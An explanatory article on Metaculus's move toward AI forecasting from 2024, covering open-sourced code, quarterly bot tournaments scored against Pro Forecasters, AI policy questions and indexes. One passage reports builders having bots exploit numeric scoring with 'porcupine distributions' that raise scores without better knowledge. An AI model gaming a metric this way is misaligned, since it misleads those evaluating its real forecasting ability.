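# Metaculus's turn toward AI forecasting from 2024: open code, bot tournaments and AI policy questions

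## What Metaculus is and what changed in 2024

Metaculus is a website where people give probabilities for future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. Its questions range from elections and disease outbreaks to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in November 2015, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In September 2022, the company became a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets a business write a public purpose into its charter (Metaculus, 2022). It had just passed one million predictions, on some 6,000 questions. Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions.

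Nobody bets on Metaculus. On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus asks for the probability itself. Deger Turan, its chief executive since April 2024, explained why this matters in The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*, a podcast interview of 28 August 2024. A trader who thinks the market's 60% is right has nothing to gain by trading, so that opinion never reaches the price. A Metaculus user who thinks so can simply enter 60%. (Money does come in elsewhere: Metaculus pays cash prizes in tournaments and hires some of its best forecasters.)

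### From a question to a score

Metaculus once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. Staff write many of the questions, but any logged-in user can propose one, and moderators select and edit the proposals. Most of the care in writing a question goes into the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding how it turned out. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, because two careful readers who understand them differently are forecasting different things, and one of them will get a bad score as a result.

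Once the question opens, each forecaster uses a slider to set a probability, which they can change or withdraw until the question closes. Metaculus hides the combined forecast at first so that early guesses don't influence later ones. Once the outcome is known, an administrator resolves the question. This question resolved No because unemployment fell below 5% before the deadline. An administrator can also resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Forecasters receive no scores in either case.

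The combined forecast is the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Turan called it a weighted mean in the interview, but Metaculus's help page describes it as a median. The help page has a worked example with three invented forecasters and a five-day question that resolves Yes. Alex stays at 80%. Bailey enters 60% and withdraws after the third day. Cedar enters 20% on the second day. The Community Prediction starts at 70%, falls to 60% when Cedar joins and to 50% when Bailey leaves. A plain average would have fallen to 53% when Cedar joined, because outliers affect an average more than a median.

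Each forecaster then gets a peer score, which compares their accuracy with everyone else's. Alex ends on +96, Bailey on +10 and Cedar on −106, which add up to zero. Bailey scores −6 on the first day, when Alex is the only other forecaster, and +8 on the second day with the same forecast, because Cedar has joined and is doing much worse. A peer score therefore depends on who the other forecasters are, which matters once some of them are programs.

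Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the Community Prediction placed in the 99.5th percentile of the 2023 forecasting contest linked to the blog Astral Codex Ten, and in the 97.7th percentile a year later. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that few individuals beat the Community Prediction.

Metaculus pays some people, called Pro Forecasters, to forecast. It looks for people with strong records who explain their reasoning clearly. In one project, Metaculus sent its Pro Forecasters' estimates on respiratory disease to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in monthly reports. Metaculus also has bots, which are programs that use a language model to research a question and submit a forecast without human help. It leaves bots out of its combined forecasts by default.

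### The change of chief executive

Turan's predecessor was Gaia Dempsey, who joined as an adviser and then drove the company's pandemic project before becoming chief executive. Under Dempsey, the company settled on four main areas: biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI. The September 2022 announcement also covered a new team for AI forecasting, which at that point mostly meant people making forecasts about AI. The engineer Lawrence Phillips led the team, which had three more jobs open.

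At Stanford, Turan had used early language-processing tools to sort some two million public comments on US internet regulation. He then founded Cerebra Technologies, which forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand for governments, hedge funds and retailers, according to *Vehbi Deger Turan*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists. After the privacy researcher Peter Eckersley died in September 2022, Turan took over the AI Objectives Institute, which Eckersley had founded, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2023). The institute aimed to steer what AI systems pursue without holding AI back. Its Talk to the City software uses language models to group thousands of free-text opinions into a few distinct viewpoints, so that officials can read them.

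By his own account, that work led him to forecasting, because software could now show what a community wanted but not whether a given policy would achieve it. He discussed this with Dempsey and eventually took over her job. He seems to have held both positions for a time, since Consistently Candid's *#12 Deger Turan on all things forecasting*, a podcast episode from the time of the first bot tournament, lists him as president of the institute and head of Metaculus.

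The main dates are these:

- April 2024: Turan becomes chief executive.
- 5 June 2024: Turan (2024) publishes a plan to open the site's source code to outside developers.
- 8 July 2024: the first quarterly tournament for bots begins, part of a year-long series with $120,000 in prizes.
- 7 October 2024: a staff member who posts as christian (2024), in *Metaculus Is Open Source*, announces a completely rewritten site with public code.
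- 12 February 2026: Turan introduces FutureEval as the "new home for AI forecasting", on a news page where Metaculus now gathers its posts on the series. Until then the series had been the AI Forecasting Benchmark.

### What Turan wanted from AI forecasters

The August 2024 interview is the fullest account of Turan's reasons from that year. He kept returning to the phrase "epistemic security", which he never quite defined, though he described how it could fail. Bots would discuss the future among themselves, people would come to treat their conclusions as better founded than anything a human could work out, and nobody outside could check them. He compared this to legal documents, which most people can't read and so have to take on trust. Epistemic security therefore seems to mean that people can see and test the grounds for what they hear about the future, which even a very accurate forecast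 might not allow.

He said that on a visit to Taiwan he showed a Metaculus forecast about a Chinese threat to the island's electricity grid to someone who worked with the government. The forecast had jumped from 30% to 40%, and no one had left a comment explaining why. The person told him the number was no use without a reason.

This is why Turan put usefulness ahead of accuracy. He argued that good forecasts already existed but governments and companies mostly didn't use them. To help with a decision, a forecast has to be about that decision. He wanted "mini-Metaculuses", collections of questions built around one goal, such as reducing homelessness in San Francisco. These could help someone with another $5 million to spend on that goal decide whether to build two more houses or pay for lobbying. He also wanted indexes that combine about 30 narrow forecasts to help answer a question too vague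 to ask directly, such as whether electric vehicles will be good for the environment.

All of that requires a great many questions and enough forecasters to answer them. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, noted that even Metaculus's famous AGI questions had drawn fewer than 1,500 people, then pressed Turan on the fact that a million new questions might need a billion predictions. Turan agreed that human attention was the scarce resource and said that launching 10,000 questions a day would help nobody.

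Turan hoped that bots would take on some of the work by making first forecasts for people to improve, which would produce decent answers much faster. Bots could also write out their reasoning for a few cents, at a length no human forecaster would attempt. The tournament was also meant to track AI capabilities over time, which might give early warning of important changes. He expected teams of people using bots to do best, though he admitted that he had no data on this yet.

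The easily produced explanations are the weakest part of the case. A language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any number, so the rationale doesn't show that the forecast is sound. Turan himself worried that the text might look right but be wrong and too hard to check. The early bots gave some grounds for this worry. In one set of questions about measles cases, he said, their forecasts for neighbouring ranges left about 5% for the range in between, but they gave that range 65%, so the probabilities added up to well over 100%.

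Labenz also raised the danger that if many institutions came to rely on a few AI models, those models might all go wrong at once, much as a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike had crashed computers around the world that July. Turan's answer was decentralisation, with many groups running their own versions of the site and trying their own methods. That would help against a single point of failure, but less so if all those groups built their bots on the same two or three language models.

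Labenz's conclusions went further than Turan's in places. Labenz suggested handing the forecasting to AI and said this already worked, with effort and some caveats. He also guessed that a combination of bots would soon rival the Community Prediction and perhaps pass it. Turan replied that such a result would not make the world better on its own, and he had said earlier that "AIs are forecasting and humans are just watching" was not what winning would look like. Turan didn't say that Metaculus planned to replace its forecasters, though a listener could come away from the episode thinking so.

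### What "pivot" could mean

Turan spoke of a new "chapter". Metaculus did not use the word "pivot" in the June plan, the long interview or the agenda that Metaculus's Sylvain Chevalier wrote, with Turan's input, as the new site neared completion. That agenda is mostly about writing better questions, supporting decisions and making forecasters' reasoning easier to follow. It mentions language models as helpers, for example to suggest starting values on questions that few people visit, but has no heading for bots that compete as forecasters.

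So the word needs a definition before anyone can test it, and there are at least three candidates.

Metaculus was asking questions about AI before 2024, so if the turn toward AI means a change in what it asks about, the change would have to be one of degree, with more such questions or more partners who act on the answers. The site's two best-known AGI questions date from 2020, AI was one of Dempsey's four areas, and Aguirre had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI and other technologies. Metaculus was also running questions close to policy. *Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament*, which was online by May 2024, asked for forecasts to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The announcements from the preceding months listed in EA Forum's *Metaculus* include questions on AI benchmarks and on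 whether generative AI infringes copyright.

The turn toward AI forecasting could mean that AI became a forecaster on the site. In that sense it began in July 2024, with the start of regular bot competitions that paid prizes and used human forecasts for comparison. A stronger reading is that bots now shape the forecasts readers see on ordinary questions. That would be a much bigger change than running a quarterly bot contest, and the default exclusion of bots from the Community Prediction is evidence against it.

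Pivoting to AI could also mean that Metaculus gave up other work to make room for it. This is the strongest sense of the word, and probably what people usually mean when they say a company has pivoted. Testing it requires a comparison with Metaculus's work before Turan, which covered a broad range of subjects. Metaculus forecasters helped strengthen the CDC's flu forecasts during the 2023/24 season. Dempsey also worked with the Federation of American Scientists to prepare a tournament on climate tipping points, the subject of FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*. If Metaculus pivoted in this sense, projects like those should have become less common after April 2024 while the AI projects grew.

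## The open-source release and the AI policy work

Metaculus published its code on 7 October 2024, a week after Turan's deadline of the end of September. Outsiders could now read the programs that run the site, including those that score forecasters.

In the June plan, Turan (2024) argued that a site built for public benefit depends on forecasters' trust, so they should be able to audit its code and propose changes. He also argued that the company would gain ideas and the help of developers it couldn't afford to hire. He invited researchers to try their own ways of combining forecasts on Metaculus's past data, and nonprofits to build internal forecasting sites from the code.

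Staff had discussed all this before he arrived. They held back partly because of security and the state of the code, and partly because some forecasters might find exploits in it and gain an unfair advantage. Turan thought the risk acceptable because a new scoring system had run for some time without trouble. This is weak evidence, because the code was closed during that time, which made flaws harder to find. From 10 September 2024, Metaculus also offered between $200 and $2,000 to the first person to report a security hole, with the top rate for one that was easy to exploit and affected most users. But its examples are mostly leaked passwords and personal data, and none is a way to inflate one's score.

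The code carries the BSD 2-Clause licence, which is among the most permissive. According to GNU's *License:BSD-2-Clause*, anyone may use, change and redistribute the code if they keep the copyright notice and the disclaimer of warranty. A company can build and sell a closed-source product based on it, which some other open-source licences forbid.

Turan had said in June that Metaculus, too, might still sell proprietary products to businesses. Metaculus now sells private copies of its platform, billed monthly or annually and hosted on its own servers or the client's. An organisation with capable engineers can install the free code instead.

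### Reusing the code

The main objection on the EA Forum came from someone at QURI, a nonprofit that builds forecasting software. They welcomed the decision but expected the code to be a "monolith", too large and tangled for others to run. All of QURI's work was open source, but they knew of nobody who had copied its main web applications and run them. They suggested splitting off useful parts, such as the tool that draws probability distributions, so other sites could adopt them.

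One developer replied that they had never run QURI's software but had learned a lot from reading the code of Squiggle, QURI's programming language for estimates. The critic accepted this, but pointed out that Squiggle is a small library and Metaculus is a whole website. Another commenter knew several organisations that wanted an internal forecasting system and couldn't find a good open-source one to start from.

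The rewrite that autumn partly met the objection, since christian said it was done to make outside contributions easier. To run a copy, a developer still has to install a database, a caching service and two programming environments, then start the server, the web pages and the background tasks separately. The database's default name appears throughout the code, so anyone who picks another may have to edit several files. A professional developer would have no trouble with this, but a small charity might.

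*The State of Metaculus* (christian, 2025) reported that, four months after the release, a third of code contributors came from outside the company and a dozen organisations had forked the repository (made their own copies of it). That is a better start than the critic predicted. But making a fork takes only a few clicks, so the figure shows interest rather than a dozen working sites, and christian mentioned only "inquiries" about self-hosted versions. The outside contributors may also have written much less than a third of the code.

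### Forecasts for AI policy

The Chinese AI Chips Tournament, which christian and Aldred announced in *Metaculus Launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament* (2023), began on 6 December 2023, four months before Turan became chief executive. Its second round opened on 11 January 2024, also before he took over. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wrote the questions to support the think tank's work on whether China could make its own AI chips. One question was how much of Nvidia's revenue would come from China. Another was whether, before 2033, a Chinese firm would market an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the equipment used to make the most advanced chips. Metaculus lists 27 questions and no prize money.

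Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) had the stated aim of improving US policy, but its forecasts weren't meant to inform any particular decision. One question from the second round, on whether any company in China would buy AI chips in bulk from the US or its allies by the end of 2026, has since resolved Yes. The forecast wasn't much help, as the Community Prediction stood at 50%, from only 29 forecasters whose views differed widely. The other questions may have gone better.

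Threshold 2030 was a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024 on what AI might do to the economy by 2030. Metaculus and the AI research group Convergence Analysis hosted it, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it. *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) describes how 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters worked through three scenarios, from better versions of existing chatbots to AI that outperforms people at all mental work. For the most extreme scenario, participants imagined unemployment as high as 40%. They also drew diagrams linking measurable indicators to larger outcomes. In one, the length of clinical trials indicated how strictly governments regulated AI-designed drugs, which affected productivity.

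On the first day, Metaculus also asked participants what they expected to happen, apart from the scenarios, and their answers were much less extreme. By 2030 they expected 9% fewer programmers and 6% more physicians, with labour's share of the world economy roughly stable. Cheng and colleagues read the contrast as a sign that participants expected AI to spread slowly. But participants had to write about the extreme scenario whether or not they believed in it, so the contrast may simply mean that many thought it unlikely by 2030. The conference produced an 80-page analysis and more than 80 proposed forecasting questions. It also found a "glaring lack" of research on concrete economic policies for AI, but didn't supply those policies.

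Metaculus returned to the subject of jobs in April 2026 with a Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, made with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. At the launch, Metaculus pointed out that the US government projected employment growth of about 3% over the next decade, while its own forecasters expected a fall of about the same size. In one set of forecasts from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, employment is up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035. The hub is for people such as policymakers and career planners, who otherwise rely on federal projections that come out every two years. *Labor Automation Tournament* (2026) offers $35,000 in prizes. Metaculus will pay out $20,000 of that in 2036, for questions that resolve after 2031.

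The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* report had meanwhile proposed a way to find questions whose answers would be most informative about some larger question. Metaculus put ten of the report's AI questions on its site so that people could follow important developments. Those questions also partly inspired Metaculus's own, quicker method for finding informative questions.

### How the AGI Readiness Index works

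Turan had wanted indexes for vague questions like "Will we be ready for AGI in 2030?" Metaculus's indexes run from −100 to 100. Hickman explained in *Announcing Indexes* (2025) that an index's author chooses narrower questions and gives each one a weight, based on how informative it is, and a direction, which determines whether a Yes raises or lowers the total.

The questions for the AGI Readiness Index came from a workshop that Metaculus ran in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before then. They debated the suggestions, looking for questions that didn't overlap too much, and then each had ten points to distribute. Eight questions remained, and two tied for first place. One was whether laws would require AI companies to follow their own safety policies, with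 outside audits and transparency, and the other was whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents.

Hickman described the index as a weighted average. The simplest formula that fits the scale converts each probability *p* to 100 × (2*p* − 1), so a certain Yes scores 100, an even chance scores 0 and a certain No scores −100. The sign flips for questions where a Yes would be bad news.

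A miniature index with two questions and invented weights shows how weighting affects the result. In mid-2026, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier* was an 11% chance of such collaboration on safety research. A Yes would be good news, so this question contributes −78. The chance that a company would release a frontier model in 2029 without outside evaluation was 75%, which gives +50, but this becomes −50 because a Yes would be bad. If the collaboration question has three times the weight of the other, the index is (3 × −78 − 50) / 4, or −71. If the weights are swapped, it is −57, so the world looks noticeably readier even though the forecasts are the same.

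The weights are therefore a judgement about what readiness means, as Hickman openly said. She hoped people would disagree with them and allowed that weights could be entirely "vibes-based". The index lets readers see that judgement and argue with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's method is more rigorous but requires much more of its users.

Metaculus presents its *AGI Readiness Index* as showing whether forecasters expect the world to be prepared *if* AGI arrives in 2030. But the collaboration question asks only what will be true on 1 January 2030, regardless of how close AGI is. AI companies might well cooperate more if AGI were about to arrive. A forecaster who thinks that unlikely will mostly be predicting how companies will behave when AGI isn't imminent, and the index can't separate that from a prediction about how they would behave if it were.

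In January 2025, Metaculus was preparing two more indexes, one on AI for the public good and one on China's AI capabilities. Neither is among the three it listed in 2026: a 21-question index on how fast society adopts AI, a 40-question index on threats to US democracy, and the readiness index.

### Clients, partners and funders

Metaculus calls many organisations partners, though their financial relationships with it differ. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, is a funder, and its *Metaculus Platform Development 2024* (2024) records a grant of $2.75 million to improve the platform, in the hope of better forecasts on subjects such as AI and pandemic preparedness. The Future of Life Institute is also a funder, through Threshold 2030. It already had ties to Metaculus, as Aguirre co-founded both organisations.

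The CDC and the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates are the most likely paying clients. Metaculus names both where it advertises tournaments as a service, but does not say what either paid. It is not known whether IAPS, the Forecasting Research Institute, Convergence Analysis or the two organisations behind the labour hub paid Metaculus anything. The same is true of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor US democracy, though donors on the funding site Manifund helped pay for the GiveWell prizes.

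By September 2025, Metaculus was advertising for a head of consulting, with a base salary of $200,000 to $250,000, to build a "sustainable revenue stream" (christian, 2025, *Metaculus is Hiring a Head of Consulting Services*). The advertisement mentioned demand for forecasts on AI governance, geopolitical risk and public health. Metaculus' *Work With Us* also offers to test language models and run bot tournaments for organisations.

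### What continued

The AI policy work had a precedent in 2023, when Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a workshop called AI Pathways. Metaculus described four possible worlds in 2030, asked experts which developments would lead to each, and added probabilities from Pro Forecasters. Threshold 2030 had the same funder and target year, and applied much the same method to economics.

Metaculus also continued its general forecasting. The CDC's outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory season included combined probability estimates for the first time. GiveWell wanted help predicting the results of its grants, and Metaculus offered $5,500 for useful comments. Bright Line Watch asked Metaculus users and 500 academics the same questions about US democracy to compare their answers. Metaculus covered elections with a journalist from *El País*. More than 3,000 people entered its 2025 contest with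 Astral Codex Ten.

Most of these examples come from the company's own review of its year, which lists successes and doesn't show how staff divided their time. A later outside source, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), still included the Metaculus community's forecasts, alongside those of experts and of three other companies' AI systems. This project, too, had added AI forecasts, but it kept the community's.

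Prize money gives more support to the idea of a pivot. The first bot tournaments, in 2024, offered $30,000 a quarter, according to Metaculus. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* announced a $50,000 pool for the spring 2026 tournament. The Metaculus Cup, the regular contest on general news, offered $5,000 when it launched in 2025. The fall 2026 season offered the same, plus $2,500 if the Community Prediction beat a guest forecaster (Metaculus, 2026).

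| Contest | Date | Prize pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI Chips | December 2023 | $0 |
| Bot tournament | Each quarter from July 2024 | $30,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2025 | $10,000 |
| Bridgewater | 2025 | $25,000 |
| Bot tournament | Spring 2026 | $50,000 |
| Labor automation | 2026 | $35,000 |
| Metaculus Cup | Fall 2026 | $5,000 |

The bots' pool was ten times the Cup's, but prizes are a poor measure of a company's priorities, because a sponsor may supply the money and some contests need less of it to attract entrants. More than 17,000 people registered for the 2025 Bridgewater contest, where a good result could lead to a job at the fund, and Metaculus counts 3,348 participants. A contest for bots may need bigger prizes because building a bot takes more effort than entering a forecast with a slider.

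## How the tournaments compare bots with Pro Forecasters

The text used to train a language model may include the answers to a published test. A forecasting tournament avoids this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, such as a future election. Metaculus also argues that forecasting is a good test of general ability. A forecaster has to find the relevant facts, understand how one event leads to another and reason under uncertainty, much as someone making a plan does.

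Bots can also be tested by backtesting, which means asking them about past events while keeping later news from them. This takes fewer resources than a tournament, but it is hard to keep out all the later news. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had won prizes with forecasting bots. One described a search that was supposed to return only old articles but returned one that had since been edited. The search service hadn't detected the edit, and the new version contained hints of the outcome.

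Metaculus therefore chose live questions. *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (christian and Aldred, 2024) set out a plan for four quarterly contests. Five to ten yes/no questions would open every day and stay open for 24 hours. Only bots could enter, and the site did not show them the Community Prediction, which they could otherwise have copied. Each forecast needed a written rationale, which was not scored. By 17 July, OpenAI and Anthropic had donated credits so that builders could run the companies' models for free, which probably steered some builders toward those models.

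### One season from start to finish

The rules have varied slightly from season to season. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 outside builders entered bots and Metaculus ran 42 of its own. Metaculus released about 50 questions a week, one every two hours, day and night. Each question closed after two hours, and a bot had to fetch it, research it and submit a probability before then. Builders could improve their bots during the season, but the bots had to forecast on their own.

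Ten Pro Forecasters answered a random sample of about 100 of the bots' questions and had two days for each. They worked in a private part of the site, where the bots could not see their forecasts, but they could see one another's and discuss them in the comments. After Metaculus removed questions with problems, 93 remained that both the Pro Forecasters and the bots had answered.

Metaculus put those 93 questions aside and ranked the bots on the other 255. The top ten became the bot team. The ranking uses each bot's total score, so a bot can't reach the team with a handful of lucky forecasts.

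The bots have to qualify on separate questions because a few of the 96 would probably do well on any 93 questions by luck. When Metaculus published its method in September 2024, it pointed out that if someone flips each of 100 fair coins five times, about three will land heads every time. If Metaculus picked the bots that did well and then reported their scores on the same questions, those bots would look better than they are.

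Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts. On a yes/no question it takes the median. On a multiple-choice question it takes the median for each option and adjusts the results to add up to 100%. On a numeric question, where each forecaster gives a probability distribution over a range of values, it averages the distributions. The Pros on a team work together, but the bots never exchange any information.

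### What a basic bot does

Metaculus's own entries, the Metac Bots, are simple. One question from spring 2026, in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. For a question like this, a Metac Bot does the following:

1. It runs one search, usually through the news service AskNews, and gets back a summary of recent reports.
2. It puts the summary into a prompt of about 30 lines, along with the question, some background, the resolution criteria and the date.
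3. It sends the prompt to a language model five times, since the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.
4. It combines the five answers and submits the result.

The prompt gives the model the role of a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

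Nearly all the Metac Bots share this prompt, so differences between them within a season should mostly come from the models. Comparisons across seasons are rougher. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) notes that the bot using OpenAI's GPT-4o switched news sources after its first season and later got a slightly different prompt. OpenAI had also changed GPT-4o itself.

Many builders try to improve on this recipe with more elaborate scaffolding, the code and prompts around the model. Dhawka and colleagues interviewed a builder whose bot had to forecast how many "Freedom Cities" a website would list. The bot counted 29 dots in a screenshot and found that the page dated from 2022. It then looked up the author on LinkedIn and found that he had changed jobs around when the updates stopped. It gave 29 a 90% probability, and the builder was pleased with how the question went.

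That was one of the best bots in the study, but extra effort often didn't help. Another builder's bot generated 54 predictions for a question by having six bots each generate a low, a middle and a high scenario, then three versions of each, but it was among the weaker entries in the sample. Someone else did reasonably well with one model and without combining predictions. The builder of the Freedom Cities bot concluded that "complexity is unintuitively bad". Since all 15 people in the study had won prizes, it can't show whether simplicity separates winners from losers.

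The builders had more trouble with research and testing. A person forecasting the price of plywood can look it up on a hardware chain's website, but the site may block a bot. Testing a change properly takes many questions, and one builder put the cost at about $1 per question. At that rate, a test on 100 questions would cost $100, while even a good season might bring in only a few thousand dollars. Most builders mainly read through their bots' output for mistakes.

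### From probabilities to scores

A spot peer score compares everyone's forecasts at one fixed moment, which in these tournaments is when the question closes. It uses only the probability each forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If forecaster *i* gave it probability *pᵢ*, their score against forecaster *j* is 100 × ln(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*). Forecaster *i*'s spot peer score is the average of these scores against all the other forecasters.

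In the help page's example, Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20% on one day. Bailey scored −29 against Alex and +110 against Cedar, an average of about +41. That day was a fifth of the question's lifetime, so it added +8 to Bailey's ordinary peer score.

With only two sides there is nothing to average, and what remains is the head-to-head score:

- If the question resolves Yes: 100 × ln(bot / Pro)
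- If the question resolves No: 100 × ln((1 − bot) / (1 − Pro))

Here "bot" and "Pro" are the two teams' probabilities of Yes. The formula for No uses 1 minus each probability, which is that team's probability of No.

One question from the last quarter of 2024 was whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would be at or above Anchorage's highest. The bot team, a single bot that season, gave this a 12% chance, and the Pros gave it 86%. The question resolved Yes, so the bot team scored 100 × ln(0.12/0.86), or −196.9.

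Another question was whether Nvidia would have the largest market value in the world at the end of the year. The bot gave 3% and the Pros 72%. The question resolved No, so the bot team scored 100 × ln(0.97/0.28), or +124.3. But the bot did well because of a mistake. Its comments put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when it was actually about $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure.

A single outcome can't show which forecast was better founded. If the true probability of Yes was 72%, the answer would still be No 28% of the time. The bot would have scored −318 on a Yes, so its expected score would have been about −194. A Yes would also have lowered the bot team's season average, which was −8.9, by more than four points, assuming the question had full weight.

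Luck can also distort the rankings. In the provisional standings of 22 September 2024, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 40th among the bots but first against the Pros, partly because of a question about whether "Rockstar" would win a music award. The bot gave it a 1% chance, while the median bot gave it 62%. The question resolved Yes, and the bot lost 383 points in the contest against other bots. Its score against the Pros was unaffected because they hadn't answered that question.

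Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* reports that the bot team averaged −11.3 in the first season. Because all the questions that season were yes/no, this score can be converted to a ratio of probabilities. Since *e* to the power −0.113 is about 0.89, the bots gave the actual outcome about 0.89 times the probability the Pros gave it, taking the geometric mean across questions. At that ratio, if the Pros gave the right answer 50%, the bots would give it about 45%.

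The ratio on any one question can be very different. It would take about 20 questions at +10 each to offset the loss on the Miami question. For comparison, if every event had a true probability of 50%, someone who randomly answered 30% or 70% would average about −9 against someone who always answered 50%.

### Changes to the rules

In 2024, Metaculus shortlisted ten bots and then tried teams of different sizes on the questions that only bots had answered. It kept the size with the best combined forecast, which was nine bots in the first season and one in the second. Metaculus later found an error in the first calculation, which should have given ten. Since 2025 the team has been the top ten bots. Wilson and Bash say they decided on this change before they knew the results.

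The fixed rule is better, because a lone bot gets none of the benefit of combining forecasts and the Pro team always has ten members. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the top bot alone would have scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten would have scored around −2. Ten bots might not have done better in late 2024, since the single bot had beaten every larger team on the qualifying questions. But team size can matter a great deal. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the top ten bots and −12.08 for a team of all 274.

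Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025. Until then it had turned numeric questions into yes/no ones, such as whether US GDP growth would exceed 2%, partly so that bots could submit forecasts more simply. The bots did especially badly on multiple choice at first, so the mix of questions affects their average score. Multiple-choice questions made up 17 of the 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025 but only 9 of 99 in spring 2026, a change that favoured the bots. The effect seems small, though. Reweighting the bots' scores on each question type from the second quarter of 2025 to match the spring 2026 mix raises their average only from −20.03 to about −18.7.

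Numeric questions also gave the bots an advantage. When asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, for example, a bot could put all the probability on whole numbers, in a row of spikes that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Some builders had their bots do this. It raises the score without any better knowledge of Airbus, and a person entering a forecast with a mouse can't easily do it. When Metaculus notices the problem, it now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

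Metaculus has also changed how it chooses questions for the Pros. In late 2024, it gave them somewhat harder and more uncertain questions than the rest, so the bots qualified on an easier set. In early 2025, staff picked the Pros' questions by hand to cover different subjects and avoid related outcomes. The following quarter, Metaculus switched to random sampling, which is the fairest of these methods. Head-to-head scores partly adjust for difficulty because both sides face the same questions, but the adjustment is incomplete because better research helps little when there is nothing to find out.

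In 2024 Metaculus also gave closely related questions less weight, to keep one event from counting several times. Each question in a group of *n* had a weight of log₂(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so three questions about the same share price would each have a weight of 0.5 and together count as 1.5 questions. Since 2025 every question in the comparison with the Pros has had a weight of 1.

Bots had 24 hours to forecast in the first season, one hour in early 2025, two hours in the next quarter and an hour and a half in spring 2026. The Pros' limit rose from two days to three. In spring 2026 the bots forecast during the last hour and a half of the Pros' time, which reduced the Pros' advantage because the bots had access to the latest news.

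The standard set by the Pros also changes, because they have practiced as a team and use AI tools in their research. The Pros Metaculus asked said learning to work together had helped them more than the tools. Still, the tournaments compare bots that work alone with a team of people who can use AI, so a smaller gap doesn't show how bots would do against people without AI.

### Are the questions too short-term?

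Good Judgment sells forecasts by its Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a different test called ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly responds to that claim. It criticizes ForecastBench for still relying on human forecasts from July 2024 and praises Metaculus for collecting new ones. But it also says Metaculus's questions are "all by definition short-term", which limits what they can show.

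Good Judgment has an interest in human forecasters remaining valuable. Metaculus has interests too, since it sells both its Pros' services and tests of language models. The objection is factually correct regardless of these interests. Questions have to resolve soon after a season ends, or there would be no results to publish. The spring 2026 questions were all about events between January and May.

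Metaculus says it can make the questions harder by asking about events further ahead, but by the time a three-year question resolved, the models being scored would be three years out of date. A more practical option is its separate leaderboard, which tests major models with a simple prompt on most of the site's open questions, including ones outside the seasonal tournaments. Scores for slower questions can accumulate there, though they measure basic bots rather than the best ones.

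Short-term questions also have a statistical advantage. Even 100 questions often leave a wide margin of error, and collecting 100 results on events several years away would take far longer. The objection to short-term questions applies to Pros and Superforecasters as well as bots. Metaculus admitted in 2024 that its method doesn't show whether the best forecasters on one-year questions deserve trust on hundred-year ones.

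The tournaments can't show whether the gap between bots and people would be the same on other kinds of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but wants to know how far this carries over to less traditional ones, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Turan's hypothetical donor in San Francisco would need answers to conditional questions like this one.

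## What the tournaments found from 2024 to 2026

The Pro team has outscored the bot team in all six seasons for which Metaculus has published a comparison. Its lead was large through mid-2025 but had almost vanished by spring 2026.

| Season | Bots in the tournament | Head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
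| Q1 2025 | 45 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
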